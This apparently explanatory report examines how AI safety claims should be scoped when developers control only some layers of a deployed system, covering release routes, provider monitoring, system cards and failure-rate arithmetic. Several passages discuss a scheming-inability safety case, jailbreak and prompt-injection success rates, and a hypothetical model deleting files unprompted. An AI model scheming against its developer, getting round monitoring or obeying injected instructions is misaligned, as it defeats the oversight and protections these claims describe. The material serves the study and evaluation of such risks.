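# Scoping AI safety claims when developers control only part of the system

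## Who controls which part of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a product or service built around a trained model, such as a large language model. The company that trains the model often does not build the product. Another company may write the model's instructions, connect it to databases and decide who gets access, and a third may own the computers the system runs on. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nonetheless publish safety claims, which are statements that a model, product or safeguard keeps some harm or risk within a stated or implied limit. The scope of a claim depends on which parts of the final system the developer can control, observe or shut down.

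Several organisations can supply parts of a single hospital chatbot. In April 2026 Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, launched PatientGPT, which the clinical AI company K Health engineered for Hartford's patients. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026) reports that PatientGPT answers general medical questions from a large knowledge base, sometimes using details from the patient's own file. When patients ask about their own symptoms, it switches to an intake mode, which asks questions from fixed clinical flowcharts and then directs them to a doctor, a telehealth visit, urgent care or an emergency room. HealthTech (2026) reported that PatientGPT runs on Google Cloud and, with the patient's permission, reads the hospital's medical records. Palmer does not name the underlying language model.

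Vanderbilt Health names the developer of the model behind its own assistant, which asks patients a few follow-up questions and drafts a fuller message to their care team. OpenAI trained the model, Vanderbilt accesses it through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Vanderbilt's staff supply the triage rules. When a specialist firm like K Health builds the assistant instead of the hospital, a patient's question may pass through four organisations before an answer comes back.

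### The layers

The trained weights are the bottom layer, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces from a given input. They encode the model's knowledge, skills and learned habits, such as declining to help with a weapon. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the weights and so can change any of these.

The developer usually places filters and monitoring around the weights. A filter is often a classifier, a smaller model that checks each request or answer and can block it. Monitoring examines stored traffic. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page on the company's most capable Claude models, some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Anthropic therefore requires usage data from those models to be kept for a period of time. Filters and monitoring are separate programs on the computers that serve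 the model, so copying the weights does not copy them.

System instructions are text that the model receives before the user's message. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) sets out the usual ranking: the model's developer sets baseline rules that nobody downstream may override, the company building the application adds its own instructions within those rules, and users' preferences come last. The ranking depends heavily on training, since the model receives all of these as text and must have learned which to obey.

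Tools and data sources are the next part of the system. Vanderbilt's software attaches triage protocols, care-routing instructions and national nursing guidelines to every patient question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Other tools let a model search the web, run code or book an appointment.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, calls it repeatedly, and acts on its output. This turns a model that only produces text into an agent that carries out tasks. In a simpler product, the same kind of software decides which mode a conversation is in. K Health's flowcharts are part of its scaffold.

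The last party is the user, who supplies the messages and often files and saved preferences. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati told Palmer that real patients would be messier and less predictable than those in tests.

Because these layers interact, a product can fail even when no single layer is at fault. Neumann and Singh (2026) give a hypothetical example in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate classification service labels the combined text a mental health crisis, the company's server retrieves a crisis plan, and a language model writes a response to match. The result is a formal report about a moment of stress, although each component did roughly what its maker intended.

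Tests of a finished product can detect such effects without showing which part caused them. Hartford's own adversarial testing of PatientGPT found failures in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, including under-triage of urgent symptoms and invented clinical context. That figure is hard to interpret because Hartford did not specify the scenarios. It also covers the whole system, so nobody could have derived it from the model developer's tests, and it does not show whether the weights, the records or the flowcharts caused the failures.

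### Five release routes

A model reaches its users by one of five main routes, and the route largely determines what the developer can see afterwards. The table shows the usual arrangement. "Builder" means the company making the product, such as K Health.

| | Developer's own app | Programming interface (API) | Cloud reseller | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained weights** | Developer | Developer | Developer trains; cloud usually hosts | Builder's data alter them; developer or cloud hosts | Anyone with a copy |
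| **Filters and monitoring** | Developer | Developer; some customers can limit logging | Cloud, developer or both, by contract | Developer or cloud | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose |
| **System instructions** | Developer; users add preferences | Builder, under the developer's rules | Builder, under the developer's rules | Builder, under the developer's rules | Whoever runs the copy |
| **Tools and data** | Developer, plus connections the customer turns on | Mostly builder | Mostly builder | Mostly builder | Whoever runs the copy |
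| **Scaffold** | Developer | Builder | Builder | Builder | Whoever runs the copy |
| **User's input** | User | Builder's users | Builder's users | Builder's users | Anyone |
| **What the developer can see** | Conversations, within privacy settings | Requests and answers, or only classifier metadata | Anything from full traffic to nothing | Training files and later requests, if it is the host | Nothing |
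| **What the developer can switch off** | Features, accounts, the model | The customer's access | Depends on who runs the service | The altered model, if it is the host | Nothing already downloaded |

Developers have the most control over their own apps, such as ChatGPT or Claude, but even there a business customer can turn on connections that send data to outside companies. Some products also can't be offered through the developer's app. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), for customers who handle patient data under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, bars them from creating accounts for patients directly on OpenAI's services. A hospital under those terms that wants a chatbot for patients has to offer it through its own product.

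A developer can monitor use of its model through the API, which lets a builder's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Under its health terms, customers sending patient data must use a setting that stops OpenAI from logging content for human review. Automated screening still runs, and OpenAI may indefinitely keep the classifier type, dates, counts and confidence scores, but not the text that triggered the classifier. OpenAI could therefore learn that a hospital's traffic had repeatedly triggered a classifier, and suspend the hospital's access, without having a record of what any patient wrote. The customer is responsible for monitoring individual users.

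These terms have exceptions. After written notice, OpenAI may withdraw particular models from the no-logging settings for particular customers. It may then store those customers' content in encrypted logs that human reviewers cannot read unless the law requires it. Where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged content and have people read it. When the model uses a tool that sends data to a third party's server, that party's retention rules apply.

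Cloud resale is the least uniform of the routes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock and does not give those companies access to the accounts where their models run. The usage information they receive has changed quickly. Under the version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* in force in April 2026, AWS stored no prompts or outputs and might share only anonymised classifier statistics with a model's developer. Two months later, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By November, AWS had taken over retention and review for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. AWS stores all traffic for these models for up to 30 days, its own staff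 may review what the classifiers flag, and it does not share the stored material with Anthropic. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for both models by default on every platform.

Anthropic is introducing automated monitoring of traffic held in the customer's own cloud storage. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes systems that scan a rolling window of this traffic and send any warnings to the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. Anthropic, as the developer, supplies the detector, and the customer decides what to do about most of what it finds, though Anthropic's real-time filters and enforcement systems still apply.

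Other clouds divide the work differently. Microsoft's own personnel analyse prompts and outputs for abuse on the models it serves directly through its Foundry platform, and some customers may apply to modify that monitoring. For Claude on the same platform, however, Anthropic appears to run the model on infrastructure it manages while Microsoft handles identity and billing, according to a forum post on Microsoft Learn that cites Microsoft's documentation. Sometimes the same company develops the model and runs the cloud. Quadrivia, a health technology firm, uses Google's Gemini models on Google's own platform for its clinical assistant's reasoning, according to Google Cloud. A buyer therefore cannot tell who monitors a model just from knowing that it runs in a cloud. The developer's contracts do not automatically carry over either. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate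 Agreement (BAA)*, the company's health-privacy agreement does not apply to Claude bought through a third-party cloud.

A fine-tuning service lets a builder upload examples and get access to a customised model, usually without holding the weights. The host keeps the model on its own machines, so it can inspect or withdraw it. OpenAI includes fine-tuning jobs in its 30-day abuse logs and does not offer its zero-retention setting for them. In its April 2026 terms, AWS described automated tests on customised models and warned that customers might still have to pay for jobs that failed because a model's responses conflicted with the original developer's licence or policies.

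With open weights, the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. Outsiders can then examine the model in ways no other deployment route allows, but the developer can no longer observe its users. Neumann and Singh add that open weights do not make the product transparent, because the software around the model can stay hidden from auditors. Cloud providers may also monitor the open models they host less closely than closed ones. For example, AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models for up to 30 days but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

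### The documents that carry the claims

On most of these routes, no one can see the whole system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best how they will use a system but may not know of limitations that others found earlier in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, for the point beyond a company's contract partners where it can no longer see the chain. Builders still have to make decisions without that information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies building systems on general-purpose models depend on assurances from upstream about how the model behaves. They also owe assurances of their own. For example, the 2024 version of OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* requires customers to test the service for accuracy in their own uses and to disclose the limitations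 of its output to the healthcare organisations they pass it to.

Developers put their assurances mainly into four kinds of document. The oldest is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (posted in 2018, published in 2019). It is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses and its test results for different conditions and groups of people. The paper's examples were a smile detector and a model that scored comments for toxicity, both built for fairly narrow tasks. The developer writes the card when releasing the model, mostly for the engineers and data scientists who may use it.

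System cards came from the complaint that a model is only one component of a system. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises along the whole path from data through model to product. Meta wrote its 22 cards for general users, mostly to explain how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for the long safety document that accompanies a major model release. It reports results from their own tests and sometimes from outside evaluators, and its readers include researchers, business customers and policymakers. Google publishes similar material as model cards and Microsoft as "transparency notes", so a document's label doesn't reliably show what it covers.

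A frontier safety framework is a policy that a developer writes ahead of the models it will govern. It sets out the safeguards the company must have in place if a model reaches dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with biological weapons. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The company's decision-makers are meant to follow the framework, and governments and the public can hold the company to it. In risk reports, which are newer, a developer periodically argues to its own leadership, outside reviewers and officials that its models pose a stated level of risk.

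The model's developer writes all four, usually without knowing what others will build. OpenAI can test its weights and filters, but Vanderbilt's staff chose the triage protocols. At Hartford, K Health built the chatbot, and patients decide which symptoms to mention. This leaves open what a developer can truthfully promise about the layers it does not run.

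## What a safety claim asserts and when it overreaches

A safety claim has seven parts. The object is the thing the claim describes, such as a set of weights, a model with filters around it or a finished product. The property is what the developer promises about it, for example that it will not help anyone build a biological weapon. The claim also covers certain configurations and certain users and attackers, sets a threshold for acceptable harm, applies for some period and rests on assumptions. A published claim can leave most of these parts unstated. "Our model refuses harmful medical requests" gives only an object and a property, so a hospital that buys the model has to guess the other five parts.

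A test result becomes a safety claim when someone draws a conclusion from it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call a bare benchmark score descriptive. They call it normative once the people reporting it use it to argue for a deployment decision, to place a model below a danger threshold or to call a safeguard adequate. For example, a 94% refusal rate on a public set of harmful prompts is a measurement, and it becomes a safety claim when someone gives it as a reason to launch a hospital chatbot.

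### The parts of one published claim

Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It published this as a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports their findings. They considered the case unusually explicit for a public justification of a model release, but could not establish several parts of the claim.

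| Part | Question it answers | What the reviewers found in DeepMind's claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Object** | What does the claim describe? | "AI model" could mean the language model alone or include its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails |
| **Property** | What does the developer promise? | The wording was very broad, though DeepMind seemed to mean only harm from misalignment |
| **Configurations** | In which setups does it hold? | "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
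| **Users and attackers** | Who is using or attacking it? | It was unclear whether the claim covered people misusing a model that was also scheming |
| **Threshold** | How much harm is too much? | DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own limits, including losses above $1 billion |
| **Period** | How long does it hold? | DeepMind did not say what behaviour would end the claim, though some of the abilities in question are ones developers want to improve |
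| **Assumptions** | What else must be true? | Severe harm requires great stealth |

DeepMind's argument depended heavily on that last assumption. DeepMind reasoned that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). It used tests to argue that Gemini fell short. The reviewers found severe accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases a mistake passed through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it. A model with that kind of access could do similar damage even if it were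 conclusively shown to lack stealth.

A threshold needs a unit, such as prompts or responses, as well as a number. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Those figures put the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the testers drew five responses from each prompt, 1,640 in all, and that Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers of the card therefore cannot calculate the rate of harmful responses, even though responses are what users receive.

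Some thresholds are relative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes absolute claims that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose from marginal claims that it is at least as safe as an earlier version or a competitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its protections. Such a comparison can be true even if both models are too easy to misuse.

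### Capability, behaviour, safeguard and risk claims

Safety claims also differ in the kind of property they assert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains examples of four kinds. Both names refer to the same weights. Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards for customers Anthropic has vetted.

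A capability claim asserts that a model cannot do a dangerous thing well enough to matter. Anthropic made such a claim, with some uncertainty, when it judged that its model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, although it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known one. A capability claim concerns the model's best performance, so anyone can refute it by getting the model to do the task once by a method that works reliably, even with the filters off. The evidence for the claim is therefore only as good as the testers' efforts to draw the ability out. Kaur recommends trying the testers' method on a model known to have the ability. If the method seldom finds the ability there, its failure on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

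Behaviour claims describe what a model tends to do. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often. It also reported that the safety instructions in its own app, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of such single requests. A company that uses the model through the API writes its own instructions, so it cannot assume the same improvement. Error rates also depend on the mix of requests. OpenAI built some of its behaviour tests for Astra from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

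A safeguard claim is about the protections around a model. Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This claim does not extend to Mythos 5.1, which lacks some of the protections that the testers were trying to break. Because the claim describes the result of a search, its strength depends on how many people tried to find such a jailbreak and for how long.

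A risk claim is an overall judgement based on what a model can do, what it tends to do, how well the safeguards work and how people will use it. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model acting against its developer's intentions. By September Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from this source at "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations were disclosed. A customer relying on the earlier rating could have found it out of date without having changed anything in its own product.

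The same promise can amount to different kinds of claim, depending on how the developer keeps it. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes three places where a developer can restrict a model: the training data, the weights and the surrounding system. A developer that says its chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent may have removed the chemistry from the training data, trained the model to refuse or added a filter. Users of the developer's app would see much the same result each time, but the results would differ if another company replaced the filter or somebody retrained the weights.

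### Overclaims

An overclaim is a claim whose scope or strength goes beyond its evidence and argument. The part about scope has a simple formal definition. Let *A* be the set of configurations the claim covers, *T* the set the developer tested, and *B* the untested configurations that a sound argument connects to the tests. The claim overreaches if *A* contains any configuration that is in neither *T* nor *B*:

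*A* ⊄ *T* ∪ *B*

The same definition applies to users, attackers and time periods. A claim can also be too strong within the tested configurations, for instance if the developer asserts a failure rate of one in a million after a thousand tests.

No developer can test every configuration, so safety claims depend heavily on *B*. Fable and Mythos provide an example of a good bridging argument. If Mythos cannot complete a weapons task, then Fable probably cannot either, because it has the same weights and its extra safeguards only restrict what it does. Anthropic can therefore test Mythos and make a capability claim about both. But if an attack fails on Fable, it may still work on Mythos, which may lack the filter that stopped it. The argument also does not cover a customer who connects either model to specialist biology software, because the software might supply the skill that the model lacked.

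DeepMind's claim is broader than its evidence supports. The outside reviewers observed that its wording went beyond misalignment, and read literally it would include severe harm from a model's unintentional mistakes. Tests for stealth and situational awareness provide no evidence about those mistakes.

A safety claim that goes beyond the developer's evidence is an overclaim, even if it turns out to be true. Suppose a developer tests a model without access to patient records and then announces that it gives safe triage advice in hospital products. The model may turn out to give excellent advice with records attached, but the developer had no grounds for saying so. If the developer said it had tested the model with records, that would be false. "Built for safe healthcare" would be vague, because readers couldn't tell which configurations it covers and so couldn't show that it went too far.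 The developer might instead describe the test without records accurately but leave out another test in which the records caused failures. Every sentence would then be true and within its scope, but the omission would mislead a hospital that planned to attach records.

A developer can repair an overclaim by running more tests, supplying an argument or narrowing the claim. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI narrowed its claims by adding a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The caution limited what readers could conclude from the existing test results, which did not change.

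### Two calculations

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If each test has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.1%, according to the rule of three, which estimates the upper limit by dividing three by the number of clean tests. At 10 million uses a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be far smaller, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the upper limit to one expected failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests.

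Kaur uses this arithmetic to defend safety benchmarks as well as to criticise them. If a harm occurs once in a hundred responses, 299 prompts are enough to catch it at least 95% of the time. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. But if a harm occurs once in a thousand responses, a model would pass all 520 by luck 59% of the time. Comparing models takes even more prompts, and a developer needs about 3,679 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate. A benchmark run with no harmful responses is therefore decent evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones, which include many of the catastrophic harms that frontier safety frameworks address.

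These figures also assume that the tests are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 3,000 tests then carry roughly as much information as 1,580 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 19,000 failures a day. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but correlation always makes a run with no failures less informative.

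Attackers raise a different problem because they can keep trying. If each attempt at a jailbreak independently has a 2% chance of working, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. To keep the chance of any success in 50 attempts below 1%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

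An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. In one of its jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n* attacks. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, OpenAI instead reports an average per query, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts and about a 65% chance in 500.

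Real attempts are seldom independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A 2% average could mean that 2% of harmful requests always work and the rest never do, so repeating a failed request would achieve nothing. However, an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more than 64% of the time. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

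Neither calculation applies to a configuration that nobody tested. Suppose a model deletes important files in one task out of ten when it has access to a command line, but the developer runs all 3,000 tests without that access. The tests find no failures, and three million more would find none either. The upper bound of 0.1% is correct for the tested setup, but the failure rate in a product with a command line is 10%. Likewise, the 2% in the jailbreak example applies only to the tested combination of model, safeguards and attack method. A new filter might lower it, and a new tool might raise it.

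Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers elicit harm, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how they choose their samples. A clean result places no upper limit on failures in real use without some assumption linking the test conditions to real use. Kaur also compares the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary users, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks.

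### Whether safety can belong to a model

Some researchers object to most safety claims about models, however carefully a developer limits them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on what someone does with it. The model sees only the request, and an attacker can leave out anything incriminating, so the model lacks the information to tell harmful uses from legitimate ones.

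Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may read like an ordinary work email, telling an employee about an urgent deadline and asking them to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To stop a model from writing such emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary work emails too. They apply the same reasoning to disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

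Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for problems such as accidents and bias. They also accept exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They still think training models to refuse is somewhat useful.

Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argued that it sometimes makes sense to put protections in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting around it, and rejected blanket statements that exclude either. Narayanan and Kapoor already allow exceptions, so the disagreement is partly about how many there are. Readers commenting on the essay raised a more basic objection. One observed that model properties can make a system unsafe even though they may not be enough to make it safe. Another raised the case of a model that does something malicious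 without any user asking for it. Missing context does not explain that failure, because no user has concealed anything.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the text of a request is a poor guide to its purpose. It proposes that providers get context by checking a user's institutional affiliation or identity, which are harder to fake than a story in a prompt. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers works on a similar principle. A safety claim that relies on these checks would cover the model and the checks together, so it would not hold for a copy of the weights alone.

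Safety engineers have had a version of this dispute for longer. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which starts from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and works back to its causes. "Upstream" safety is the work AI developers do on general models before anyone knows their exact use. They note that a humanoid robot needs limits on its force around frail people in a care home, while in a factory its most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. Even an electric motor is hard to assess out of context, because the analyst has to consider every arrangement a carmaker might choose, such as one motor on each wheel or one on the rear axle.

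They still see a use for upstream tests, which can identify kinds of failure for downstream engineers to investigate. A developer might find that a model does badly when its inputs differ from its training data. An engineer building a self-driving car on that model could then ask whether the car would misread road signs after crossing from France into Germany, and whether those errors would hurt anyone.

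Capability claims fit O'Keefe's position best. If a model cannot design a new weapon under any prompt, an attacker gains nothing by hiding the purpose of a request, because the claim does not depend on the model judging requests correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has little force here. Anthropic's September judgement about known weapons suggests that model capability now matters more than they allowed when they argued that instructions for making pathogens were already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. A capability claim still covers only the weights and tools that the developer considered. McDermid and colleagues also doubt how strong an argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands how these models work.

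Whether a behaviour claim can describe the trained weights depends on whether the request reveals the harm. "The model refuses when users ask for sexual images of children" can describe them, subject to instructions and attacks, but "The model does not help phishers" cannot, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. O'Keefe's case for working on the model is also strong for unprompted misbehaviour such as deleting files, though its frequency may change with the model's instructions and tools. McDermid and colleagues would add that a refusal rate does not by itself establish the level of risk. They contrast jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent with traditional safety engineering's failure targets of one in a million, and say that whether the gap matters depends on the use.

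All three positions treat claims about safeguards as claims about the wider system. A filter that reads one request at a time lacks the same information as the model, so Narayanan and Kapoor trust monitoring more, because it can examine hundreds of requests from one account. O'Keefe's reply allows for this because it treats protections around a model as a separate choice from changes to the model. McDermid and colleagues warn that safeguards may share a weakness. If a developer builds a filter from the model it is meant to check, both may fail because of the same blind spot.

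The case against model-level safety is strongest for claims about risk. The risk from a model depends on who uses it, what it can reach and who gets hurt when it fails, and none of these is a property of the weights. Changes to a model can still lower the risk in many settings at once, as O'Keefe's position implies, and a missing capability can rule out some harms wherever the model still lacks it. For example, if a developer finds that a model sometimes invents clinical details, a hospital can test its own chatbot for that failure. The hospital still has to find out how often this happens with its own patient records, and whether a nurse would notice in time.

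## What system cards claim, and for which configuration

A hospital that wants to test its chatbot for known weaknesses will usually start with the system card for the underlying model. A card seldom describes a single system. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers four versions of one model. A "helpful-only" version, made during training, shows what the model can do without safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has the finished model's trained behavior, including its refusals. Fable 5.1 adds the filters used for the general public. Anthropic also ran some tests in claude.ai, where Anthropic's own instructions affect the answers.

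The card states which version each section tested, so a careful reader can tell results about the weights from results about the product. It is less consistent about Mythos's safeguards. Its explanation of the tests describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but its product description says that Mythos relaxes certain safeguards for vetted customers. The version those customers use may therefore have more safeguards than the version tested.

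### The cards side by side

The table compares claims about biological misuse, cyber misuse and harmful requests. It covers Anthropic's two September cards, OpenAI's September documents on GPT-6 Astra, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and OpenAI's August 2025 card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. The last two describe older models, but they show how differently developers set the limits of their claims.

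| Model | Claim | Configuration tested or described | Production safeguards | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological misuse** | | | | |
| Opus 5.5 | Can help make known weapons, but falls short of the threshold for novel ones | The model's abilities, compared with Mythos 5.1 | Not part of the capability claim; the product has them | Rests partly on weaknesses that Mythos 5.1 also had |
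| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The same | Mythos 5.1 | Off | Anthropic holds the judgement "with some uncertainty" |
| gpt-oss | Did not reach OpenAI's "High" level, in biology or cyber | A copy that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm | None that OpenAI can enforce | Attackers can retrain it, and OpenAI cannot withdraw it |
| **Cyber misuse** | | | | |
| Opus 5.5 | No evidence found of a critical-severity jailbreak | The model with its cyber filters | On | The wider margin against jailbreaks is temporary |
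| Fable 5.1 | The same | Fable 5.1 | On | Filters block some harmless work |
| GPT-6 Astra | "Even stronger safeguards" than before | Astra with OpenAI's protections | On | The most advanced cyber features go to selected testers first |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reached an alert threshold but not the critical capability level | The model, measured against Google's framework | Google says mitigations remain active | Google may update the card |
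| **Harmful requests** | | | | |
| Opus 5.5 as an agent | Refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested | Coding and computer-use settings | Off | The card states that the safeguards were missing |
| Mythos 5.1 | Handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models | Mythos 5.1 | Off | Instructions in claude.ai improved the results |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safer than GPT-5.6 Sol | Difficult requests from real use and human attackers | Offline tests, by OpenAI's usual practice | The comparison is with one earlier model |
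| gpt-oss | About level with OpenAI's o4-mini | The model as released | None that OpenAI can enforce | Builders may need to add their own |

Developers have good reason to switch safeguards off when they measure dangerous abilities, because filters could hide an ability that would reappear if someone got past them. That is why Anthropic's biology claim for Fable 5.1 rests on tests of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss and trained a copy to be as harmful as possible. It did this before publishing, so its claim covers one kind of downstream change.

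Even a capability result can depend on the surrounding software. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's newest pair, released in November, as again one model with two sets of safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

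The teams also ran into operational problems, which the card attributes at least partly to particular product surfaces and tools. If a company built software for biologists on the same model, the model's poor scientific judgement would probably persist, but problems caused by the original tools would not. The feasibility scores are therefore good evidence about the setup the teams used, and weaker evidence about the same model with better laboratory software.

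The Google DeepMind safety page describes the model cards as summaries and directs readers to separate reports for full results. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry from a service that tracks companies' terms, the model reached the alert threshold for cyber capability, which signals greater ability than its predecessor had, but stayed below the critical level. Because this claim names a capability threshold, it is more precise than a promise of "safe" cyber behaviour. The statement "Mitigations remain active" is harder to use, since a builder needs to know whether the mitigations are in the weights or in Google's service.

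The longer reports can contain cautions that affect how far readers can rely on a summary. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it looked for scenarios in which the model might give attackers meaningful help towards severe biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm. It calls its estimates of that harm highly uncertain, because there is little historical or experimental data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it hopes fuller information will help downstream developers. For developers in a hospital or laboratory, that information includes the caution about the estimates.

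OpenAI states in its April card for GPT-5.5 that it ran the tests offline, meaning outside the live service, unless otherwise noted. It also explains when results for one configuration can stand in for another, which a broad claim requires. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model with a setting that does more computing in parallel, so OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computing could change the risk or the safeguards needed.

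xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) takes a more direct approach and covers both the programming interface, which builders use, and the web product.

### Claude Opus 5.5, with and without its safeguards

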